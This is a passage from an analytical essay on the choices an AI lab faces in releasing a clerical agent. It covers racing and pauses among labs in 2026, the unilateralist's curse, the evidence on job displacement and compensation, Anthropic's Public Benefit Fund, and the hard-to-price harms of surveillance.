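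A careful lab may also take customers from a careless one. Suppose the rival's agent has a 0.4% chance of causing an accident if it serves everybody, and the lab's agent, which has a 0.1% chance, wins half the customers. If the danger is proportional to the number of customers, the combined chance falls to 0.25%, and that reduction is worth 450,000 WELLBYs a year. But if the rival publishes its weights, a single reckless user could cause the accident, so winning customers would not reduce the risk.

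Amodei admits that while a leading company can pull others more strongly towards safer practices, its lead also accelerates the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He adds that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks this works less well.

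Critics made a similar case against OpenAI in its early years. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an online essay, says that before OpenAI existed, DeepMind was far enough ahead of other AI labs to take its time over safety. However dangerous DeepMind already was, the essay argues, a credible competitor made it more dangerous. Each team trusts itself more than the other, so it may skip some safety work to finish first, and the other team sees this and hurries too. By publishing its results, OpenAI also helped other groups join the race. The essay considers it more likely that neither lab's research would lead to superintelligence, but argues that OpenAI would then be drawing money and talent away from people working directly on long-term safety.

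The close race that the essay warned about did happen, but how much of it OpenAI caused is less clear. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already investing heavily in similar research in 2015, and one of them might have caught up with DeepMind anyway.

### What a lab gives away by publishing

In January 2016, Sutskever told Reddit users that OpenAI would constantly re-evaluate its strategy, and in an email that month he told his co-founders where he expected this to lead. He was responding to Scott Alexander's essay against open AI, and he accepted its worry that if AI improved suddenly, open code could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and he thought it "totally OK to not share the science" if everyone benefited from the finished product. For the time being, he favoured sharing everything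 because it helped with recruitment.

Sutskever evidently believed that a lab's choices affect its rivals. His email, which OpenAI released in 2024 during its dispute with Musk, also shows that openness had a purpose he hadn't mentioned on Reddit. People who joined or supported the lab because it was open had reason to feel misled when it stopped being open.

EleutherAI came to the opposite conclusion and released its own models. Connor Leahy, who had once decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, gave the group's reasons in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021). OpenAI had already described how it built GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and any well-funded organisation could reproduce it. Leahy thought that withholding EleutherAI's versions would stop few dangerous people but would prevent researchers without a large company's budget from studying the safety of such models.

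The replacement argument is most convincing here, because others would have caused the harm anyway but would not have provided the benefit. In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 snapshots of each taken during training, so that researchers could watch abilities develop. Companies had little reason to publish anything like it. A nonprofit that releases something a company would have released a month later brings the benefit forward by only a month, so it will usually achieve more with work that nobody else would do. But Leahy's reasoning depends on EleutherAI staying behind the leading labs, because a group that published the world's most capable model couldn't say that criminals already had access to something similar.

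### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." It made the promise because it feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions.

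Under the promise, a careful rival's progress is a reason to help rather than to hurry, which reverses the replacement argument. But OpenAI judges whether the rival is careful enough and close enough, and it could always decide that it was closer itself. If two labs both made this promise, they would have to agree on which was ahead before either could help the other.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. Its directors came closest in November 2023, when they approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Altman, and Anthropic declined. They did not publicly describe this as keeping the Charter's promise. Euronews (2026) noted that Altman's principles of April 2026 do not mention stepping aside and describe OpenAI as "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years ago. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so it is unclear whether the company considers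 itself bound by the clause.

Investors who paid for a share of OpenAI's success would strongly oppose handing its staff and computers to a rival. A nonprofit with no business could more easily keep a promise to do so, especially if, before any rival came close, it named an outside judge and set a test for when the promise applies.

### The unilateralist's curse

Labs may release too much even if none of them is racing and all of them want what is best for humanity. Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose five labs could each release the same harmful agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release good. The chance that at least one releases it is

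*1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%*

If ten labs could each release a technology on their own, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would release it is 65%. The most optimistic lab in effect decides for everyone, and it is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

Bostrom and his colleagues propose several remedies. Labs can share and discuss their evidence before any of them acts. A lab that can't do this can still consider what the others' restraint implies. Suppose half of all such releases are harmful and each lab judges correctly 90% of the time. A lab that judges a release good should be 90% confident. If it learns that the other four labs studied the same agent and judged it harmful, its confidence should fall to about 0.14%. A commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* similarly advises anyone about to damage a shared resource to take others'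 restraint as evidence that they are making a mistake. Silence is weaker evidence than a stated judgment, though, because the other labs may not have built the agent or may be withholding it for commercial reasons.

Labs can also defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote. With five labs, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful agent less than 1% of the time.

The usual objection to deference is that it blocks good acts too. If a release needed the approval of all five labs, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release harmful, they would block 41% of good releases. A majority vote would again be wrong less than 1% of the time, but only if the labs make their mistakes independently. Labs that hire from the same universities and run the same tests will often be wrong together, and then a lone dissenter may be right. A lab that wants to publish evidence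 of a danger in everyone's models is also acting alone, but it shouldn't need its rivals' permission.

Pausing has the reverse difficulty, because it keeps a dangerous agent out of the world only if every lab holds back. If each of the five labs independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 59%.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, so that it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The exception may be realistic, since a lab that pauses while a careless rival is close behind may only change who builds the dangerous system. But a lab with a close rival is also under the most pressure to neglect safety, so the promise no longer holds when the public most needs it. *Same Song,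 New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, similarly argues that Anthropic would never have to keep its later pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because one of them would always refuse.

The pressure for restraint grew over the summer. In July, employees of the leading labs called in an open letter for pacing frontier AI development. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car, but pointed out that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down, so any of them could still overtake the others.

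In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted them to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on safety standards and limits on speed with other companies in democratic countries. He also wanted governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to give evaluators this access. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

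Later that month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's 30 November essay that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this very substantial, given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified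 tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week halt would give up about as much progress as a twelve-week halt a year before. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which would make up some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

### Whether rivals copy restraint or exploit it

Rivals have copied one of Anthropic's steps. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR and three other organisations were beginning to assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. But embedding evaluators need not delay a lab's next model, as a pause would, so this is weak evidence about whether rivals would match a pause.

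The evidence about pauses is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training within about three months of each other, but OpenAI was responding to its own failures, and Anthropic said it was raising its standards. Either might have done the same without the other. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei claimed in October that holding back Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in emphasising Anthropic's sacrifices, however. Even if he is right that rivals gained ground, those already training their next models would have done so without trying to exploit the delay.

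Outsiders also can't check how much Anthropic gave up in November. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining. Anthropic told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought.

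A lab may be able to become safer without falling behind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that takes computing power for safety research from its customers instead of from its work on new capabilities, so every new capability still arrives on time. In the main scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the same stages of AI progress as in Gan's model of risk ceilings, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Slowing capability research as well would lower that chance by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of services. These figures depend on forecasters' judgments, and a rival could still win the customers the lab neglects, but a lab that fears being overtaken could start with this approach.

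The labs would probably need help from governments to slow down together. An agreement between competitors might count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful, according to UA.News. President Trump rejected Amodei's call, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

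The new evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. Those inside each lab could record its planned training dates and use of computing power, then check whether its plans changed after a rival announced a pause. A lab that postponed training might be copying the pause, and one that brought training forward might be exploiting it. To separate these responses from the effects of a shared scare, such as the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluators would need to compare pauses that rivals knew about with pauses that they didn't, and they would need more than the handful of pauses in 2026. Until that evidence exists, a lab that wants to hold back could announce a pause with a fixed end date and offer to extend it if its rivals join, which would limit what it loses if they don't.

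## Job displacement and gains that others receive

Whether or not its rivals hold back, a lab that releases the clerical agent makes some people better off at other people's expense. Under option B, access through the lab's servers, each of the 200,000 people who lose their jobs loses 40 times as much as each of the 20 million users gains. The users' total gain is still larger, because there are 100 users for every displaced worker. Anyone who approves of B has to explain why many small gains can justify a smaller number of large losses, and needs to know how large those losses are.

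### Compensation that winners could pay

A change passes the Pareto test if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any important technology would pass. Option B fails, and so does option C, access for vetted institutions only, because under C about 10,000 people would lose their jobs.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay. Suppose a displaced clerk would need $56,000 to be as well off as before. Compensating all 200,000 clerks would cost $11.2 billion, or $560 per user. B passes if the average user would pay up to $600 for the agent, but fails if that figure is only $300, even though the users' gains in WELLBYs still exceed the clerks' losses. Because the test measures gains in money, an agent with rich users also passes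 more easily.

Hicks thought that if governments kept approving changes of this kind, almost everyone would probably gain in the end, because people who lost from one change would gain from others. That is less reassuring if the same people keep losing. For example, a clerk who loses work to an AI agent and retrains as a bookkeeper may lose that work to the next agent.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the compensation test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners compensate the losers, nobody is worse off and the Pareto test is enough. If they don't, the fact that they could have is little comfort to the losers, especially if the losers were already poor.

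People who care only about total wellbeing could approve the release even if the winners didn't compensate displaced workers, though they would favour compensation if a dollar did more for a displaced clerk than for the user who gave it up. People who think the lab must justify itself to each person it harms may consider the release permissible only if the winners pay.

### Small gains and large losses

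In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. His colleagues can free him immediately only if they interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thought they should interrupt it no matter how many people were watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to what the technician suffers. By the same reasoning, the lab should compare one clerk's loss of 2 WELLBYs with one user's gain of 0.05 and withhold the agent, even if it had a billion users.

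If this argument applies to every technology, it rules out cars, which few people would ban even though they save most drivers only a little time each day and kill some people. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise in which smaller claims count only if they are large enough compared with the most serious competing claim. On this view, relieving headaches might not justify a death however many people benefited, but curing enough people of blindness might. Job loss is less serious than death, so the users' gains might count, but nobody has shown where the cutoff lies. The benefits of a tool that diagnosed cancer would meet it far more easily than those of a tool that answers letters.

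Supporters of adding up gains and losses can reply that everyone might have accepted the gamble beforehand. Someone who knew only that she was one of the 20.2 million people affected would have about a 1% chance of losing 2 WELLBYs and a 99% chance of gaining 0.05, for an expected gain of about 0.03. But real clerks already know they are clerks and never agreed to the gamble, so they have no reason to feel bound by it.

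### Extra weight for people who are worse off

Instead of ignoring small gains, the lab can count some people's losses more heavily. Economists who work in money often use equity weights, which rise as income falls:

*weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η*

If η is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for a clerk who earns half the average income as for someone who earns the average. The British Treasury recommends an η of 1.3, at which the clerk's dollar would count about 2.5 times as much.

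These weights correct for the fact that a dollar matters more to a poor person. Life satisfaction should already reflect this, because a clerk who loses $1,000 will probably report a bigger fall than a lawyer who loses the same amount. A lab that multiplied the clerk's lost WELLBYs by the Treasury's weight would count this difference twice.

Prioritarians weight gains for a different reason. They hold that a gain in wellbeing matters more morally the worse off the recipient is. Derek Parfit distinguished this view from a belief in equality, pointing out that prioritarians aren't concerned with how people compare with one another. Prioritarians would give a badly off person's gain the same importance even if she were the only person alive.

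| Weight on job losses | A or B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 65,000 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 100,000 | 55,000 | 0 |
| 2 | −100,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 4 | −900,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5.5 | −1,500,000 | −25,000 | 0 |

C becomes the best option at a weight of about 1.6, and withholding the agent becomes best at 4.25.

Prioritarianism gives a weight that high only if it favors the worse off strongly enough. Suppose users start with a life satisfaction of 7, and clerks fall from 6 to 5. If the moral value of a year is the square root of a person's life satisfaction, a point lost by a clerk counts 1.13 times as much as a point gained by a user, and B stays ahead. If the value is minus one divided by life satisfaction, the weight is 1.65 and C is slightly ahead. But the lab must then apply the same formula to the accident's victims. If they fall from 7 to 4, each point they lose counts 1.76 times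 as much as a point gained by a user, which makes B worth about −187,000 and C about 41,000.

Both formulas give priority to the worse off, and no experiment can show which is right. Evidence can help determine whether losing a job is worse than the lab assumed, and the answer has the same effect on the sum as the choice of formula.

### What people lose with their jobs

Economists who study job loss usually look at mass layoffs, such as a firm dismissing a third of its staff, because the cause is more likely to be the firm's own trouble. A person dismissed alone may have been struggling anyway.

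*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, uses quarterly records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986. It compares people who left a firm around the time of a mass layoff, after working there for at least six years, with similar people who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left. Five years after leaving, they were earning about 25% less than the comparison suggests they would have otherwise.

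Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) uses American social security records to follow men for up to 20 years after mass layoffs. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, with losses in later years discounted. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was above 8% lost 2.8 years' earnings. For a clerk on $40,000 a year, those losses are $56,000 and $112,000.

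Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), matched Pennsylvanian earnings records to death records. Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates were 50% to 100% above the expected level in the year after displacement and still 10% to 15% above it 20 years later. If that excess lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

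Surveys also show that life satisfaction falls when people lose their jobs. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Andrew Clark and colleagues estimate that unemployment in Britain lowers it by roughly 0.7 points on a 0–10 scale. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years and found in 2004 that, on average, those who became unemployed did not fully regain their former satisfaction even after finding new work. An earlier German study, by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998), found that most of the drop was not due to lost income. If so, replacing a clerk's full salary still won't leave her as well off as before, and B would fail the Pareto test even with generous compensation.

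The lab's estimate of one point for two years looks reasonable for the unhappiness of being out of work, but it leaves out early deaths. If a year of life at a satisfaction of 6 is worth 6 WELLBYs, a clerk who also loses a year of life loses 8 WELLBYs in total instead of 2. That is equivalent to a weight of 4, and losing a year and a half is equivalent to a weight of 5.5. An average loss of about two and a half months of life per displaced clerk is enough that the lab should prefer C to B.

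Findings about long-serving men in Pennsylvania may not apply well to clerks, most of whom are women. Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie studied everyone who lost a job when Swedish workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988. Men's mortality rose by 44% in the first four years but not in the longer run, and women's did not rise. For a 40-year-old man with a normal 0.2% yearly chance of dying, that means an average loss of about seven weeks of life. If three in ten displaced clerks were men, B would stay ahead on the Swedish figures, but C would overtake it on the Pennsylvanian ones. A better estimate of this effect among today's office workers would therefore help the decision more than a better estimate of the time users save on letters.

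### Young workers and AI since 2022

AI has not yet caused mass layoffs large enough to show up in American employment figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. From November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, while employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

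Young workers did much worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

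This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The declines were largely in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew in occupations where people use it mainly to help with their own work.

Interest rates and remote work could also explain part of the gap. Rates rose sharply from 2022, which may have hurt technology firms and other employers of young graduates. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be exposed to AI, and employers may have changed how they staff them after the pandemic. But the gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and allowed for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring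 of young people for exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

Education is harder to rule out, because the gap shrinks when the researchers allow for how much schooling each occupation requires. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Some of the difference between exposed and other jobs also began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update, adds that the gap is smaller in national surveys, and that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

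The gap is well documented, but its cause is still uncertain. It also differs from what the lab in the example expects. The lab counted 200,000 people losing jobs they already had, and studies of mass layoffs measure what such people lose. A 22-year-old who is never hired in the first place loses something different, and the nearest evidence on that loss concerns people who leave college in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who did so in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less, and that the difference halved within five years and disappeared within ten. This loss is smaller than the one a long-serving worker suffers in a mass layoff.

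### How much one lab is responsible for

The 19% gap reflects every difference between exposed jobs and other jobs over three and a half years, including the effects of every AI company's products, so a single lab can't treat it as the effect of its own release.

Suppose a country has 190,000 fewer young people in office jobs exposed to AI than the million it would otherwise have had. If AI caused half of the shortfall, it accounts for 95,000 jobs. A lab that supplies a tenth of the AI those offices use has a share of 9,500 jobs. But if nine in ten of its customers would switch to a rival, withdrawing its AI would restore only about 950 jobs. A lab with the only agent good enough to run an office unsupervised could be responsible for a much larger share of the lost jobs than its share of sales.

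The lab should use the figure of 950 to decide whether to withdraw, but it would be wrong to compensate only 950 people. If every supplier did the same, most of the 95,000 would get nothing. Suppliers would avoid this problem if each paid for its share, which is 9,500 people for this lab.

### What a lab can do besides withholding

Davis and von Wachter estimate that displaced workers lose about twice as much when unemployment is high, so a lab could open access first in countries where jobs are plentiful. It could also expand access slowly enough for normal turnover to absorb the change. If a tenth of clerks retire or change jobs each year, employers who cut their clerical staff no faster than that needn't dismiss anybody. They would stop recruiting instead, which moves the loss onto people looking for their first job. That is probably better, since young people have time to choose another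 career, but the loss is harder to see.

The lab can favour uses that assist workers, for example by designing the agent to draft letters for a clerk to check and by charging more for unattended use. The payroll figures give some support to this approach, though occupations where AI mainly assists people may have been growing for other reasons. Assisting workers also doesn't guarantee that they keep their jobs. If each clerk can handle 25% more letters and the number of letters stays the same, an office that needed 100 clerks will need only 80.

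Anthropic's Claude Corps programme places paid fellows with nonprofits to help them use its model. Fortune (2026) reports that at least 400 host organisations will each receive $10,000 and free credits. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* gives the example of Allies Against Slavery in Texas, whose only government affairs employee used Claude to analyse more than 750 state policies on trafficking. That employee could hardly have done this alone, and the charity might never have hired anyone else to do it. The benefit is less comfortable when a small office would otherwise have hired a junior analyst, who then misses out on a job.

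A lab can also publish what it knows about how people use its model. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on Anthropic's records of people's requests, which few outsiders could have collected, to separate jobs where AI replaces tasks from jobs where it assists. These records don't show whether an office hired fewer people, so a lab that sells to employers could ask large customers to report their staff numbers by age. Brookings's review of the research so far describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which groups and places are most exposed and which could adapt best to losing jobs. Staff numbers would help test such forecasts and show where support is most urgent.

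### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

One ambitious recent plan for sharing the gains came from a company rather than a nonprofit lab. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. If each rise is measured from the last milestone, as Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026) describes, the fund could reach 11% once the company is worth about 3.4 times the starting value.

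Anthropic said the fund might, for example, address disruption to workers, and that it might give money directly to particular groups. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with AI's effects on the economy. In April, OpenAI, whose foundation makes grants, proposed a broader Public Wealth Fund that would own stakes in many companies that benefit from AI and pay the returns to the public.

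Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At that price, 5% of the company is worth about $75 billion, enough to pay $56,000 each to 1.3 million displaced workers, or about 7% of the roughly 18 million Americans who do office and administrative work. Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead. Divided equally, they would be worth about $220 to each American or $9 to each person alive, which would barely help someone who had lost a career.

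If AI replaces many workers, AI companies will probably be worth more, so a fund that holds their shares will have more to give when more people need it. But the fund would have to sell shares or receive dividends before it could pay anyone, and a fall in the share price could leave it short of money.

Anthropic has left open important details about the fund's governance and the valuation at which the extra 2% steps begin. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the company will say more about both in the coming months. Infobae reported in November that Anthropic had transferred 846,840,960 shares, but after the company had gone public, WFTV still described the fund as a plan.

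The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. This lets it pay individuals in ways a charity could not and exempts it from the rule that foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University as saying the drawback is that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for lobbying or political giving. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said the announcement was more a statement of intent than an act.

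Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, its stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". Displaced workers seem to belong to the last group, but this duty doesn't settle how much weight each interest should get. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, which gives some protection against favouring stockholders. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so they could probably approve the fund without anyone else's support. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' view that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

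Wolfolds thinks the hardest part may be identifying the people whom AI has affected. A dismissed bookkeeper may not know whether her employer bought an AI agent, lost a customer or moved the work abroad, and a young person who never got an interview knows even less. The United States had a similar problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition but required evidence that trade had contributed to the loss. A fund could avoid having to establish the cause of each loss by helping everyone who loses a job in a heavily exposed occupation, along with young people training for one. It would miss fewer of the people AI harmed, though it would also help some who weren't harmed by AI.

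### How the four views would choose

A lab that adds up benefits and harms would choose between B and C based on the size of the clerks' losses, but it might still decline to compensate anyone. By GiveWell's rough estimate, the $56,000 that would make up for one clerk's lost earnings could instead save about 11 children from dying of malaria. Other people will think the lab owes the clerk something for what it did to her and can't meet that obligation by helping someone else, however great the need. This disagreement is about responsibility, so a better estimate of her loss wouldn't resolve it.

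Believers in fixed limits disagree among themselves. On Nozick's view, a clerk has no right to make her employer keep buying her labour, so the lab violates no constraint by selling a useful tool. Rawls held that economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He applied this to a society's main institutions rather than to single products, but a lab inspired by him could refuse to release the agent until someone had funded adequate support for the people it displaced. Under that limit, B could go ahead if its users or the lab paid for the support.

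People who want outsiders to decide would have a public panel set the weight on job losses, which matters most between 1 and 2. Unions could also bargain with employers over retraining and severance before the agent is introduced. Both processes should include people trying to find work, since they may bear much of the loss.

Supporters of small steps would start with C or a limited form of B and monitor employment. Dismissals may take years to appear, but job advertisements can change within months. The lab could promise to stop expanding if its customers cut hiring of people under 26 much more than similar offices without the agent did.

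All four groups could support publishing employment data, avoiding a large release during a recession, and giving some early access to offices that want to assist their staff. They could probably also accept C if the institutions that used the agent paid to support the 10,000 people it displaced. At $56,000 each, that would cost $560 million, or $280 for each of C's two million users if they gained as much as B's.

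## Surveillance and harms that are hard to price

A clerk who loses her job knows it, and researchers can ask how satisfied she is with her life, but an employee may never find out that her manager uses the same agent to read her messages. The lab in the example has so far left this kind of harm out of its total.

Giving the harm from surveillance even a very small value could change the decision. B, access through the lab's servers, leads C, access for vetted institutions only, by 235,000 WELLBYs. Suppose B lets employers and governments read the messages of 50 million people, while C exposes nobody. B's lead disappears if those people lose an average of 0.0047 points of life satisfaction for a year. A trial would need about 2.8 million people in each group to detect a difference that small.

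The same average could result from very different harms. All 50 million people might feel slightly uneasy, or the police might use the agent to harass 5,000 critics of the government, each of whom would lose 4.7 points a year for ten years.

Measures of life satisfaction also leave out what may be the main harm, the power that records give to whoever controls them later. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept a population register that included people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews, and murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a higher proportion than in Belgium or France. The register was only one reason for the difference. But an analyst weighing its harms and benefits in 1935 would probably have counted the administrative savings and overlooked the danger.

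### What people will pay for privacy

Economists have tried to put a price on privacy by watching what people give up for it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein offered gift cards to shoppers at a mall. One card was worth $10 and kept purchases anonymous, and the other was worth $12 and linked purchases to the shopper's name. Of the shoppers who received the $10 card first, 52% kept it when they could have swapped it for the $12 card, but only about 10% of those who received the $12 card first gave up $2 to become anonymous.

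Surveys are equally inconsistent. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein (2019) asked roughly 2,400 Americans how much they valued their personal data. The median person would pay $5 a month to keep it private but demand $80 a month to give it up. For 50 million people, that is $3 billion or $48 billion a year. If each of B's 20 million users would pay $600 for the agent, its total benefit is $12 billion, so the loss of privacy is either a quarter of the benefit or four times as large.

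Market prices are lower still. In 2013 the Financial Times found that data brokers sold basic facts such as age and sex for about $0.0005 per person. At that price, records on 50 million people would cost $25,000, but this is only what they are worth to an advertiser.

Before using any of these figures, the lab has to decide which question to ask. If people are entitled to their privacy, it should ask how much money they would accept to give it up, which is a reason to use the higher survey figure. Even that figure leaves out harms people can't imagine and harms to others. For example, someone who lets an agent read her mail also exposes everyone who writes to her.

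### What people stop reading and saying

People who think someone is watching them may avoid lawful activities that could look suspicious. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the American government was collecting.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Estimates of the immediate fall in views after Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 range from about 20% to nearly 30%. Views had been rising before then and kept declining afterwards. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have exaggerated the fall by raising interest in these subjects shortly before the revelations. But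 Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. People searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested how surveillance affects speech by showing 255 people a fictional news post about American air strikes and reminding some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made people less willing to express their opinions if they thought those opinions were unpopular and considered the monitoring justified.

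These studies are fairly good evidence that surveillance changes behaviour, but they don't measure how much harm the change does. Someone who decides not to read about car bombs has probably lost very little. But if thousands of people keep quiet about a government's mistakes, everyone else loses what those people would have said, and can't tell us how much the loss matters because they never heard it.

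### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) compared almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts with reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. The same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Those places may also have tightened control in other ways, so the technology may account for only part of the effect.

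The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export it. If a lab sells such tools, money spent on repression may therefore help fund better ones.

A lab that adds up life satisfaction could easily count these results as a benefit. Shopkeepers gain from quiet streets, and people who stayed at home because they feared the cameras may rate their lives much as before. The damage may appear only decades later. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compared neighbouring East German counties in different districts, where the secret police had recruited different numbers of informers. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and tended to be poorer.

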